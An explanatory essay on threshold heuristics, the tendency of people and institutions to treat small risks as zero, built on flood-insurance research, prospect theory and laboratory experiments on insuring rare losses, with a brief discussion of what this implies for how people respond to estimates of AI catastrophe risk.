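# Threshold heuristics: how people and institutions treat low-probability disasters, and what this means for AI catastrophe estimates

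## What it means to treat a small risk as zero

A threshold heuristic is a rule of thumb by which people treat a risk as zero when its probability seems to be below some level, and take it seriously when the probability seems higher. Psychologists and economists developed the idea mainly by studying insurance, where they can see who will pay a known price for protection against a rare disaster. Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues gave an early statement of it in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977). They offered it as one of two possible explanations for why people in their laboratory bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. The heuristic is now often suggested as a reason why people who live on flood plains and near earthquake faults go without protection, and it bears on how people respond to warnings about artificial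 intelligence.

### A house on a flood plain

If a house faces a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do $200,000 of damage, the expected loss is $2,000 a year. This is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size (0.01 × $200,000). The actuarially fair premium is also $2,000 a year, because it equals the expected loss, with nothing added for the insurer's costs or profit. Real insurers add a markup, called the "loading". *Ignoring Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2001) gives the price per dollar of cover as p(1 + λ), where p is the probability of loss and λ is the loading. A loading of 30% would raise the premium on this house to $2,600 a year.

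Suppose the owner ignores any yearly risk of 2% or less. At 1%, she values protection at nothing, so she turns down the policy at $2,000 and would turn it down even at $200. If she then comes to believe the risk is 2.1%, she values protection at the full expected loss of $4,200, although the risk is only slightly above her 2% threshold.

In symbols, let p be the perceived probability, meaning the chance as the owner sees it, and let L be the size of the loss. Someone who reasons by expected value puts the worth of full protection at

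V = p × L

for every p, so that doubling the probability doubles the value. Someone who uses the threshold heuristic has a threshold of concern, p*, and puts it at

V = 0 when p ≤ p*, and V = p × L when p > p*.

Later researchers credit the symbol p* to Kunreuther's *Mitigating disaster losses through insurance* (1996) and add that people set this threshold without being aware of it.

The step in the second formula has some odd consequences. An owner whose p is below p* won't buy insurance even if a subsidy halves the premium, because her valuation is zero. The size of the disaster doesn't matter to her either. If the flood would do $2 million of damage, the expected loss at 1% is $20,000 a year, but her valuation is still zero. Kunreuther and Pauly also observe that people who judge the risk to be below their threshold don't weigh the consequences, because they treat the event as impossible.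 Above the threshold, the owner can overpay. Suppose she believes the risk is 3% and a new levee would cut it to 1.9%. The levee saves her $2,200 a year in expected loss, but if she follows the rule literally, her valuation falls from $6,000 to zero, so she should be willing to pay $6,000 for the levee.

Most economists would replace the simple expected-value benchmark with a slightly different one, expected utility. In this model, a person multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility, or how much that outcome matters to her, and adds up the results. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) presents the model as the "rational" basis for protective decisions. Most people mind a ruinous loss more than its dollar size suggests, so insurance is worth more to them than the expected loss. If the owner has $300,000 in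 total and the utility of money is its square root, she should pay up to about $2,530 for full cover against the 1% flood. Ordinary caution therefore makes her refusal of a $2,000 policy harder to explain.

### Perceived probability is not the engineer's probability

The p in these formulas is the owner's own estimate of the probability. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* notes that people who don't know the true likelihood of a flood may still maximize expected utility, using their own estimates of the probability and the damage. In *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks*, Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan compared such estimates from floodplain residents in New York City with those of experts, and found that residents overestimated the probability of extreme floods and underestimated the damage.

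Thresholds are hard to spot from behaviour alone. An owner who accepts a 1% chance of a flood but thinks it would cost her only $20,000 has an expected loss of $200. So does an owner who expects $200,000 of damage but thinks the chance is one in a thousand. Both will refuse a $2,000 policy even if they apply no threshold. A valuation of exactly zero, or a jump in valuation at some probability, would point to a threshold, but a record of who bought insurance at one price shows neither.

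Botzen and colleagues asked residents directly whether they considered the probability of a flood too low to worry about. Those who said yes also gave lower estimates of both the probability and the damage. That fits the threshold account, but a person may say yes either because her threshold, p*, is high or because the probability she perceives, p, is very low.

Insurance prices also give an estimate of the probability that insurers perceive. The annual premium divided by the amount of cover is the yearly probability at which that premium would be fair. Kunreuther (2015), in *The Role of Insurance in Reducing Losses from Extreme Events*, does this calculation for O'Hare Airport in Chicago. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the airport paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover, which implies a probability of 1 in 6,000. Afterwards insurers offered it only $150 million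 of cover, for $6.9 million a year, which implies about 1 in 22. Kunreuther calls the second figure "an extremely high probability". The calculation assumes no loading, the amount insurers charge above expected losses. Frightened insurers probably wanted a large loading, so 1 in 22 overstates what they believed. Still, the price per dollar of cover rose about 276-fold, which is hard to explain as a measured revision of the odds.

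### Ignoring a risk, overweighting it, and neglecting its probability

Writers on risk often say that people are "bad at small probabilities". The phrase covers at least three kinds of behaviour that lead to very different choices.

The owner in the flood example treats a 1% risk as zero. She does nothing about it, and she would still do nothing if the risk rose modestly, as long as p stayed below the threshold p*.

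Overweighting a small risk is close to the opposite of treating it as zero. The person notices the risk and gives it more influence than its probability warrants, as if 1% were 4%. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes this through probability weighting, the gap between a stated probability and the weight it receives in a decision. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) applies the idea to losses: most people would rather accept a certain loss than face a small chance of catastrophe, even when the gamble has the smaller expected loss. Overweighting small risks therefore makes people more likely to buy insurance.

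Sunstein argues that when an outcome stirs up strong emotion, people respond to how bad it is and give little thought to how likely it is. He calls this probability neglect. His clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a study that carried some chance of either losing $20 or getting a short, painful but harmless electric shock. As Sunstein reports the results, the median payment to avoid the cash penalty was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%, which is not far from expected value. For the shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10.

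Sunstein then ran his own version with about a hundred law students at the University of Chicago, asking what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some faced a risk of 1 in 100,000 and others 1 in 1,000,000, and half of the groups read a gruesome description of the cancer. With the plain description, the median payment was $100 for the larger risk and $25 for the smaller one. With the gruesome description, it was $100 for both. The average payment still depended on the risk, though less so with the gruesome description, where it was about 80% higher for the larger risk, than with the plain one, where it was nearly three times as high. The sample was small, with around 25 students per group, and the payments were hypothetical. Sunstein accepts that people respond to probability, but argues that emotion makes them respond much less than standard theory predicts.

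The table applies each response to the flood house. The figures for overweighting and probability neglect are made up to show the general pattern of each response.

| How the owner responds | Pays at most, 1% chance | Pays at most, 2.1% chance | Pays at most, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $2,000 | $4,200 | $20,000 |
| Threshold heuristic, p* = 2% | $0 | $4,200 | $20,000 |
| Overweighting | $8,000 | $12,000 | $32,000 |
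| Probability neglect | $9,000 | $9,500 | $10,000 |

Researchers use the term "probability neglect" inconsistently. Some insurance researchers use it for people who treat a risk as zero and so spend nothing on it. *Determinants of Probability Neglect and Risk Attitudes for Disaster Risk*, an online experiment on flood insurance, ties the phrase to the zero end of prospect theory's weighting curve, where a small probability gets no weight. Sunstein uses it mainly for people whose fear makes them overspend on a remote danger, though he remarks in passing that people who neglect probability may treat some real risks "as if they were nonexistent". From here on, "probability neglect" means only the fearful kind.

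A general tendency to overweight small risks does not settle how people treat the very smallest. *Rediscovering Risk*, which discusses how consumers react to probability, warns that "near zero and one, all bets are off". People may also respond differently to the same risk. In *Low-probability insurance decisions*, Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas found that some participants paid nothing for cover and others paid far too much. The average payment in such a group could look sensible even though hardly anyone paid a sensible amount.

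### One percent of what?

A threshold of 2% means little without a unit of time. The flood house has a 1% chance of flooding each year. If that chance stays the same and each year is independent of the last, the chance of getting through 30 years without a flood is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.74. The chance of at least one flood in 30 years is therefore

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26,

or 26%. (It is not 30%, because in some of those 30-year periods the house floods more than once.) Thirty years is the length of a common American mortgage, so an owner could fairly think of her risk as 1% or as 26%.

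The choice of time period makes no difference to someone who reasons by expected value. Over thirty years, average flood losses and fair premiums both come to $60,000, so the policy is as good a deal as it was for one year. But the owner with a 2% threshold may change her mind, because her risk of a flood is 1.99% over two years and 2.97% over three. If she applies the same cutoff to whatever number she hears, an insurance agent could persuade her to buy by quoting the risk over the next three years instead of the next one.

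Slovic and colleagues proposed presenting risks over longer periods in 1985, pointing out that a 1% yearly risk becomes 22% over 25 years, which may "cast flood insurance in a more favorable light". Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) call this "broad bracketing" in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, and they treat it as an open question whether the effect lasts. People may also adjust their threshold when the period changes, and demand a higher probability over 30 years than over one, so the arithmetic shows only that the wording could matter.

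### What moves a perceived probability

A perceived probability can cross the threshold even if the hazard stays the same. One reason is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works because common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones, but vivid events are easy to remember too. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which people estimated how often 41 causes of death occur in the United States. They judged that accidents killed about as many people as diseases, but diseases killed about 15 times as many. For the owner facing a flood risk, a decade without floods could keep p well under 2%, and one flood on the next street could push it over.

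Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probability itself. Kunreuther distinguishes two forms of it: experts may agree on a range because they can't be more precise, or they may each give a definite number and disagree. Suppose one engineer tells the owner that her yearly risk is 0.5% and another says 3%. If she reasons by expected value, she can average them, get 1.75%, and value protection at $3,500. With a 2% threshold, her decision depends on which estimate she uses. She does nothing if she uses the average or the first engineer's figure, but values protection at $6,000 if she trusts the second engineer.

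### The question for AI

AI researchers and forecasters have often put the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and lasting loss caused by AI, at a few percent. A 3% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 240 million lives. But someone who uses the threshold heuristic won't do this calculation if 3% seems too small to bother with, so reminding them how terrible extinction would be may not change their mind.

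The unit of time also matters. A 5% chance of catastrophe by the end of this century, spread evenly over the years, is only about 0.07% a year. The same estimate could fall far below the threshold of an official who thinks one budget at a time, but above that of a parent thinking about a child's whole life. Experts also disagree widely about the probability, and nobody can remember a previous AI catastrophe, which could make the risk easier to dismiss. But extinction is about as frightening as an outcome can be, so the neglect of probability that Sunstein describes could push people towards doing more.

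A legislature has no single perceived probability and no single p*, so a government has a threshold only in the sense that it does little about risks its officials regard as remote and a great deal once those risks stop seeming remote. Finding out whether estimates of a few percent fall below the level at which people and governments act therefore requires studying their behaviour. The longest record of that behaviour concerns floods, earthquakes and other disasters that have already happened.

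## Theories of why small probabilities are ignored

A homeowner may turn down fairly priced flood insurance because she has dismissed the risk as too small to think about, because looking into it seems more trouble than it is worth, or because she has lived through twenty years without a flood. Researchers have built theories around each reason, and the theories differ on what would change her mind. Price and the hope of government aid also keep people uninsured, but they would discourage people from insuring against likely losses too.

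### Limited attention

Kunreuther (1998), in *A Program for Reducing Disaster Losses Through Insurance*, gives a reason for having a threshold of concern, p*. Thinking about a disaster takes attention, and collecting information and choosing a policy take time. When the probability of the disaster is below p*, insurance doesn't seem worth this effort. The more time and attention it takes, the higher p* will be.

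Kunreuther treats the threshold as the first step in deciding whether to buy insurance. A resident compares her perceived probability of a disaster with the threshold, p*, and if it is higher, she is likely to ask friends and neighbours where to buy cover. She then weighs the premium against the risk, using simple rules instead of detailed calculations. A subsidy affects only this last step. Kunreuther thinks the early steps matter less once a type of insurance is well known. He cites Risa Palm's studies of earthquake insurance in California, where homeowners decided mainly by assessing risks and costs, which suggests that most of them already knew they could buy it.

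Kunreuther and Slovic argued in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (1977) that people have to ignore some dangers. They drew on Herbert Simon's idea of "bounded rationality", which holds that people act on simplified models of the world because their mental capacity is limited. People have only so much time, energy and attention, and therefore a "finite reservoir of concern". Anyone who worried about every unlikely threat would get nothing else done.

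This argument makes ignoring any one small risk seem sensible, but the ignored risks add up. If a household faces 50 independent dangers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. Someone who ignores risks below 2% and considers each danger separately will ignore all 50. If an insurer bundled the dangers into one policy, she might take the combined risk seriously. Kunreuther and Pauly recommend bundling partly for this reason.

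Limited attention also implies that p* should vary with the other demands on a person's attention. A family coping with a serious illness might ignore a flood risk that it would have looked into a year earlier. But the argument doesn't explain why people would use probability to decide which risks to ignore. A person with little attention to spare would do better to ignore the risks with the smallest expected losses, and a rare flood that would ruin her might not be among them. Perhaps people screen by probability because it saves them from imagining the consequences. That is plausible, but it is an extra assumption.

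Kunreuther and Slovic also found that people saw insurance as an investment. They felt they were getting something for their premiums when they made claims on likely losses, and felt that insuring against hazards that never occurred was a waste of money. Someone who thinks this way could turn down flood insurance while taking the flood risk seriously.

### The cost of finding out

*Insurance Decision-Making and Market Behavior* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2005) notes that under expected utility theory, a risk-averse person who knows the risk and can easily buy insurance should definitely do so whenever the premium is below the actuarially fair one. Yet many homeowners turn down heavily subsidised flood insurance. *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) offers an explanation that keeps expected utility theory. People must spend money, time or effort to discover the true probability of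 a rare event, and having to do so can act as a threshold.

In their 2001 draft, the buyer knows how large her loss would be but not its probability or the premium. She believes the probability lies between a minimum, which may be zero, and a maximum. She can ignore insurance, buy immediately from whichever insurer she contacts, or pay a search cost, S, to learn the probability and the prices before deciding. She searches only if that gives her higher expected utility than either of the other options.

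Kunreuther and Pauly describe the resulting threshold in words: a person ignores insurance when the expected gain from searching is less than the cost. A simplified calculation, which is not in the draft, puts a number on it. Let g be what insurance is worth to the buyer after she has paid the premium, as a share of the expected loss. Searching is worth it when g × p × L is greater than S, so the threshold is

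p* = S / (g × L).

If insurance is worth a quarter of the expected loss, the loss is $200,000 and searching costs $100, then

p* = 100 / (0.25 × 200,000) = 0.002, or 0.2%.

A quarter is a reasonable figure for the owner of the flood house, who would pay about $530 more than the fair premium for full cover, or about 27% of the expected loss. If the insurer adds a 20% loading, she gains only about $130 from full cover, and her threshold rises from 0.2% to nearly 0.8%. Even without the loading, her threshold doubles to 0.4% if she thinks she has only an even chance of finding a policy worth having.

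This threshold falls as the loss grows. It is 0.02% for a wealthier owner with $2 million at stake and the same values of g and S. In both cases, the owner ignores the risk when the expected loss is below $400. Someone with a fixed felt threshold of 2% would ignore a 1% chance of losing either house. Raising the stakes while holding the probability constant should therefore help distinguish the two accounts.

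A $100 search cost can't explain why an owner would ignore a 1% annual chance of a flood. At that probability, looking into insurance is worth about $500 to her. She would give that up only if she found an afternoon of phone calls and paperwork extremely unpleasant. What she learned would also probably stay useful for years. If she counts ten years of benefits and ignores interest, her threshold falls from 0.2% a year to 0.02%. The theory works better for very rare hazards, or for people who badly overestimate what insurance costs.

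Kunreuther and Pauly cite some evidence of such overestimates from a Californian study of people who were not poor but had no health insurance. Few had searched for a policy, and their guesses about premiums were often wrong and tended to be too high. This fits the theory, though no comparable study had examined how much insured people searched.

Another difficulty is that buyers can skip the search and buy at once. If they trust insurers to compete, they can treat the premium as a rough guide to the probability. Kunreuther and Pauly acknowledge that people often don't behave this way. They suggest that many buyers expect to be overcharged, and that a persistent agent can add to this suspicion, because buyers may infer that the agent is earning a large commission from a high premium.

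People may also have little interest in the probability, even when learning it takes no effort. Kunreuther and Pauly describe an experiment by Huber, Wider and Huber in which only 22% of participants asked for probabilities when evaluating risky managerial decisions. The experimenters gave another group precise probabilities, and fewer than 20% of that group mentioned them when talking through their choices. If people weren't thinking about likelihood at all, the effort of learning it can't be what stopped them. This is also a problem for the felt threshold, because someone who never forms a perceived probability has nothing to compare with p*.

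The search-cost calculation has a further consequence when protection depends on other people. Suppose the owner could campaign for a levee, at a cost of $100 of her time, and the levee would be worth a quarter of her expected loss. If her campaigning raises the chance of the town building it by 1 in 100, her threshold is 20%:

p* = 100 / (0.25 × 200,000 × 0.01) = 0.2.

If she raises the chance by only 1 in 1,000, her threshold is 200%, so she should stay at home even if a flood is certain. If she also counts her neighbours' losses, and 1,000 similar houses are at risk, the total loss is $200 million and her threshold returns to 0.2%. A citizen who believes that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe could likewise do nothing because their effort would reduce their own risk too little, without treating 5% as zero.

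### Prospect theory

Unlike expected utility theory, prospect theory replaces probabilities with decision weights and treats outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what a person has now. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) observed in *Prospect Theory* that people have trouble comprehending extreme probabilities and so either ignore very unlikely events or overweight them. They also suggested that overweighting could help explain the appeal of both insurance and gambling. The original theory is therefore consistent with one homeowner buying no flood insurance and a neighbour paying far too much for it, but it doesn't predict who will do which.

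Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave a smooth formula for the weights:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

They estimated γ at 0.69 for losses. With p = 0.01, p^γ is about 0.042 and the denominator is about 1.05, so a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%.

A weight of 4% doesn't mean that she would pay four times the fair premium. In prospect theory, each further dollar of loss hurts a little less than the one before, so losing $200,000 feels less than 100 times as bad as losing $2,000. Tversky and Kahneman represented this by raising the size of a loss to the power 0.88. Combining this with the weights gives the most that the owner would pay for full cover against a $200,000 flood:

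| Stated yearly chance | Decision weight | Fair premium | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | $20,000 | about $26,700 |
| 1% | 4.0% | $2,000 | about $5,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | $200 | about $880 |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | $20 | about $150 |

At a probability of 10%, she would overpay by about a third, and at 0.01% she would pay more than seven times the fair premium. The formula therefore predicts that people overpay most, relative to the fair premium, for insurance against the rarest disasters. It can't explain why someone would value protection at nothing, because it gives every positive probability a positive weight. To explain that, the theory needs an earlier step in which people round small probabilities down to zero before weighting them. Kunreuther and Pauly suggest that some people do this.

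Each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, which has the opposite effect. Slovic and colleagues offered a utility curve with this shape as an alternative explanation when they proposed a probability threshold in 1977. The curve can explain, without any threshold, why people prefer to insure against likely small losses. With the 0.88 power and no probability weighting, the owner would pay about $1,660 to avoid a 25% chance of losing $8,000, but only about $1,070 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $200,000. Both risks have an expected loss of $2,000. On this account, she undervalues protection against the rare disaster but would always pay something for it.

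The course notes *Insurance* work through a case with a stronger curve, using a power of 0.8. A $1,100 premium would cover a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million. Without probability weighting, the premium feels like a loss of 271 units and the gamble feels like a loss of only 63, so the person stays uninsured. If she gives the 0.1% chance its 1992 weight of 0.84%, the gamble feels like a loss of about 531 units, so she buys the insurance. Prospect theory can therefore predict too much insurance or too little, depending on whether the weighting or the curve has the stronger effect. For small stated probabilities, the 1992 estimates favour too much.

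Kunreuther, Sanderson and Vetschera (1982), in *Prospect Theory and Insurance Behavior*, show that the curve also leads people to prefer either full cover or none. If further losses hurt less and less, partial cover is a poor compromise, because the owner pays the premium whether or not there is a flood and still faces a large uninsured loss. At a 1% risk, she would insure fully at any price up to about $5,100 and buy nothing above it. An insurer who offered her only a policy above that price might conclude that she was ignoring the flood risk, even though she would pay more than double the fair price for protection.

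People can also be very sensitive to a small probability when someone states it. In *Probabilistic Insurance*, Wakker, Thaler and Tversky surveyed people about policies with a small chance of not paying a claim. People wanted the premium cut by more than 20% to accept a 1% chance of nonpayment. On a $2,000 flood policy, that is a discount of over $400. The chance of having a flood and going unpaid is only 1 in 10,000 a year, so the expected loss from nonpayment is $20. The answers are hard to reconcile with expected utility, and they also fit poorly with the theory that people ignore all risks below a threshold of 1% or 2%. But people may have reacted to the stated 1% without multiplying it by the chance of a flood.

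The 0.69 figure describes a typical pattern, but *Rediscovering Risk* reports that studies estimating weights separately for each person find that some people underweight small probabilities. *Goals and plans in decision making* argues that neither expected utility nor prospect theory adequately explains protective decisions. It proposes that people buy insurance to meet several goals, whose importance changes with the context. One goal might be peace of mind, which many warranty buyers gave as their reason for purchasing in a study that Kunreuther and Pauly cite. A theory with many goals can fit more behaviour, but it predicts little until someone specifies which goals matter in a given decision.

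### Learning from twenty dry years

Most research on probability weights has used stated probabilities, but few homeowners learn about floods that way. Someone who faces a 1% yearly risk of flooding has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of seeing no flood in 20 years. If she sees none and judges the risk by how often she has been flooded, she will put it at zero without applying a threshold or misremembering anything.

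She also has about a 17% chance of seeing exactly one flood, in which case the same method would give her an estimate of 5% a year, five times the true figure. She has about a 2% chance of seeing two or more, which would make her estimate even higher. Across many such people in different places, the estimates would average 1%, but most people would think the risk is zero and a minority would greatly exaggerate it. Experience alone could therefore lead some people to buy no cover and others to pay too much for it. Within one town, residents would mostly err in the same direction, because they see the same floods.

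*Rediscovering Risk* summarises experiments by Weber, Shafir and Blais which suggest that people respond differently to risks they have experienced. When people learned about outcomes one at a time, for example by drawing cards from a deck, they gave rare events too little weight and common ones too much. People usually do the opposite when they are told the probabilities, and psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. It isn't clear how far the result applies to disasters, because a person can draw dozens of cards in a few minutes but needs decades to observe dozens of flood seasons. She may also remember a bad flood far better than an unlucky card.

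Kobe, Japan, may be an example of people learning from quiet years. Residents had bought relatively little earthquake insurance before the January 1995 earthquake, and Kunreuther presumes this was because the city had never had a severe one.

A careful observer would learn much less from quiet years. Suppose the owner starts out thinking her yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, an average of 0.55%. Twenty dry years are likely either way (82% at the higher risk and 98% at the lower), so they should reduce her estimate only to about 0.51%. A single flood in those 20 years would be over eight times as likely if the true risk were 1%, and should raise her estimate to about 0.9%. Some increase in concern after a disaster is therefore reasonable, particularly when the probability was already uncertain, but going from no concern to near panic is harder to defend.

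### What the theories predict

Ambiguity has different effects in these theories. In the search-cost model, a wide range of possible probabilities can make searching more valuable, because a person might discover that the risk is high. But if the experts themselves disagree, she could search and remain uncertain. According to Kunreuther, insurers also tend to charge more for ambiguous risks, which reduces the benefit of buying insurance and so raises the threshold. The 1992 weighting formula requires a single probability. Someone who relies on experience may give little weight to expert estimates, whether precise or ambiguous.

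In all of these theories, a higher perceived probability after a disaster should increase demand for insurance, though higher prices could offset this in the search-cost model. Kunreuther and Pauly note that buyers may see insurance as a "rip off" immediately afterward and not bother to investigate. The effect of a higher probability is gradual under the 1992 formula, where doubling the perceived probability from 1% to 2% raises its weight by only about 57%. With a felt threshold, a person can go straight from ignoring the risk to counting the full expected loss.

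| Theory | If the loss grows | If the probability is ambiguous | If an event has just occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt threshold | No change while p stays below p* | All or nothing, depending on the estimate she adopts | Sudden jump if p passes p* |
| Search costs | p* falls, so more people look into cover | More searching if it can settle the question, less if it can't | More searching, unless cover looks overpriced |
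| Prospect theory (1992 formula) | Willingness to pay rises in proportion | No definite prediction without a single probability | Gradual rise as perceived p rises |
| Learning from experience | Little change if she has seen no losses | Personal history counts for more than expert estimates | Sharp rise, often to above the true risk |

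## Laboratory experiments on insuring against rare losses

An experimenter can tell people exactly how likely a loss is, how large it would be and what insurance against it costs, so they don't have to search for this information or guess it from twenty years without a flood. If they still refuse fairly priced insurance against a rare loss, they must have some reason other than a lack of information. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments since the 1970s with conflicting results, partly because people answer differently depending on the units, the wording and the method of asking.

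### Imaginary urns

Slovic and colleagues asked people to picture several urns, each holding 1,000 red and blue balls. Anyone who drew a blue ball from an urn would lose a certain number of points, but a red ball had no effect. For one point, people could insure against drawing a blue ball from an urn. *To Insure or not to Insure?* (Theil, 2000) lists the six urns in one version of the game. The expected loss for each urn is one point (for the rarest loss, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 points), so the premium is actuarially fair.

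| Blue balls in 1,000 | Points lost on a blue ball | Premium | Most that cover is worth, curved utility | Most that cover is worth, threshold of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 5 | 200 | 1 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 250 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |

People bought more insurance against the likely small losses at the bottom of the table than against the rare large ones at the top. A version with eight urns added a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10,000 points and an even chance of losing two points. Kunreuther and Slovic report that people still preferred to insure against likely small losses when the experimenters subsidised the premiums or raised them to commercial levels.

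The last two columns of the table are calculations rather than experimental results. They show what insurance would be worth to someone under each of the two explanations that Slovic and colleagues offered, a threshold and a curved utility function. One column assumes a threshold of 2%. The other assumes the curve that Tversky and Kahneman later estimated (a power of 0.88), with no probability weighting.

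On the curve, cover is never quite worth its price, but it comes closest for the likely losses, so more people will buy it there if they differ somewhat in how they value losses. With a threshold of 2%, cover is worthless for the top three urns and worth its full price for the others. One person's purchases would jump between 10 and 50 blue balls, but if thresholds vary between people, the share of buyers in a group would rise gradually. The urn results therefore fit both explanations. An experimenter could tell them apart by asking people what insurance on the rarest urn is worth to them, which should be about 0.4 points under the curve and nothing under the threshold.

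The instructions alone may also have produced the pattern. Participants had to work out which insurance would leave them with the fewest negative points, and the points had no value. Skipping cover saves a point 999 times out of 1,000 on the urn with the rarest loss, but only 750 times on the urn with 250 blue balls. A participant who just wanted to come out ahead as often as possible would therefore be most willing to skip cover where the loss was rarest, however many points a blue ball took away.

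Kunreuther and Slovic describe another experiment, in which participants' pay did depend on their earnings in a game. For five hours, they ran a simulated farm on a computer, choosing crops, fertilisers and insurance against various natural hazards for each year. They too preferred to insure against likely small losses, so imaginary stakes can't be the whole explanation. But a player who went several simulated years without a rare disaster may have come to expect none. If so, the game tested learning from experience as well as attitudes to a known risk.

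### Other formats, opposite results

Theil reviews later studies that changed parts of the urn game. In 1980, Hershey and Schoemaker offered people nearly the same choices, but with losses and premiums in money instead of points. Their participants preferred to insure against the unlikely large losses.

Loubergé and Outreville (1994) suspected that people's insurance choices depended on whether they saw the questions together. They gave some students a list of risks in order of rising probability, as Slovic and colleagues had done, and gave others one risk at a time in mixed order. Students who saw one risk at a time preferred to insure against unlikely large losses. Of those who saw the list, between 40% and 60% insured against each risk, with no clear tendency either way. But one group that already knew something about the economics of risk favoured insuring unlikely large losses in both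 versions.

Theil then gave a questionnaire to 118 students at the Vienna University of Economics and Business Administration. He kept the ordered list but dropped the urns, stating losses in money and probabilities as the average number of losses per thousand. At a fair premium, 59.8% of the students insured against a 0.1% chance of losing 100,000, 57.3% against a 1% chance of losing 10,000, and 28.2% against a 25% chance of losing 400. The pattern was much the same when he set the premium above or below the fair price. These losses were also imaginary, so hypothetical stakes don't always lead people to neglect rare losses.

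Theil concludes that the 1977 result is an artefact of the experiment's design. To support this, he pooled the answers of 491 students from his own study, one group from Slovic and colleagues, and two groups from Loubergé and Outreville. Insurance purchases varied with whether losses were in points or money and with how the question expressed probability, but not with whether students saw the risks together.

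The pooled analysis is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only the group from Slovic and colleagues had losses in points and only the Viennese group had probabilities without urns. Each comparison is therefore between one group of students and all the others, and the groups also differed in country, language and decade. Theil's results are more persuasive because they show that a fairly small change in presentation can go along with a complete reversal. If people had firm thresholds of 1% or 2%, it shouldn't matter much whether they heard about blue balls or losses per thousand.

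### Real losses, one decision at a time

Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2009) ran an experiment in which people could lose money they had earned. Participants first took a quiz of 15 fairly easy questions, earning $60 for eight or more correct answers and $30 for fewer. Only one participant earned $30, and the experimenters left that person out of the analysis.

Each participant then faced 18 gambles. In each, an experimenter would draw from a mix of orange and white ping-pong balls, and an orange ball would cost the participant some or all of the quiz money unless she had paid for insurance. Participants saw the gambles one at a time, each person in a separately shuffled order. After everyone had decided on all 18, the experimenters drew a numbered ball to select the one gamble that would count. They then filled a bucket with the mix for that gamble and drew one ball.

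When the expected loss and the loading were the same, people bought more insurance against the less likely losses. This is the opposite of what Slovic and colleagues found, and of what we would expect if people ignored risks below some threshold. For example, a 1% chance of losing $60 and a 10% chance of losing $6 both have an expected loss of 60 cents, but someone who ignored risks below 2% would insure only against the $6 loss.

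Laury and colleagues removed several features of the urn game that could have caused its result. Their participants could lose dollars they had briefly worked for, instead of points. Nobody told them to finish with the fewest negative points, and they couldn't compare the gambles on a list. Only one of the 18 gambles would count, so they had no reason to accept a loss on one in exchange for saving premiums on the rest. The comparison held the expected loss and the loading constant, so neither a lower price nor a larger expected loss can explain why people favoured insuring the rarer events.

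They conclude that if people underinsure against catastrophes outside the laboratory, the low probability alone isn't the reason. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the threshold claim, that a stated probability of around 1% is enough to make most people lose interest. *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* adds some support for their conclusion. In its web experiment, people bought insurance over several periods against a hurricane with a known, constant probability and level of damage. The paper reports that 63% behaved consistently with expected utility theory, though some of them may have reached the same choices by another rule.

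A threshold could still exist at lower probabilities, such as 1 in 100,000, which are hard to represent with a bucket of ping-pong balls. In *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009) argue that people overweight low probabilities but ignore extremely low ones. The Laury experiment could have tested only probabilities that people overweight. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami also show that weighting formulas that don't account for people ignoring extremely low probabilities imply that people would fully insure against any sufficiently rare loss, even at an unfair price and with a fixed cost of buying.

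The experiment also can't show how many people valued insurance at nothing, because participants could only accept or refuse a stated price. Someone who thinks 60 cents is slightly too much gives the same answer as someone who wouldn't pay anything.

### Bidding nothing or far too much

An experimenter has to let people name their own price to find those who value protection at zero. In *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had participants bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities ranging from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%. At 1%, the bids split into two groups, a pattern called the bimodal response. Some people offered nothing, and others offered much more than the expected loss of 4 cents.

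People might bid zero because an expected loss of four cents is too small to matter to them. The experimenters therefore ran a second experiment with a 1% chance of losing $40, which raised the expected loss to 40 cents. The same split appeared and lasted through 50 rounds.

An average can hide a split like this. Suppose that six people out of ten bid nothing to insure against the $40 loss and the other four bid $1. The average bid is 40 cents, which equals the fair premium, so someone who saw only the average would think the group had judged the risk correctly. But an insurer would sell four policies whether she charged 5, 40 or 90 cents. If homeowners are divided this way, a subsidy will persuade few of them to buy.

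The zero bids are some of the best evidence for a threshold. Search costs can't explain them, because participants already knew the probability and didn't have to search for it. The curved utility function can't explain them either, since it implies a bid of about 21 cents against the $40 loss. But other participants bid high, which rules out a theory in which everyone ignores a 1% risk.

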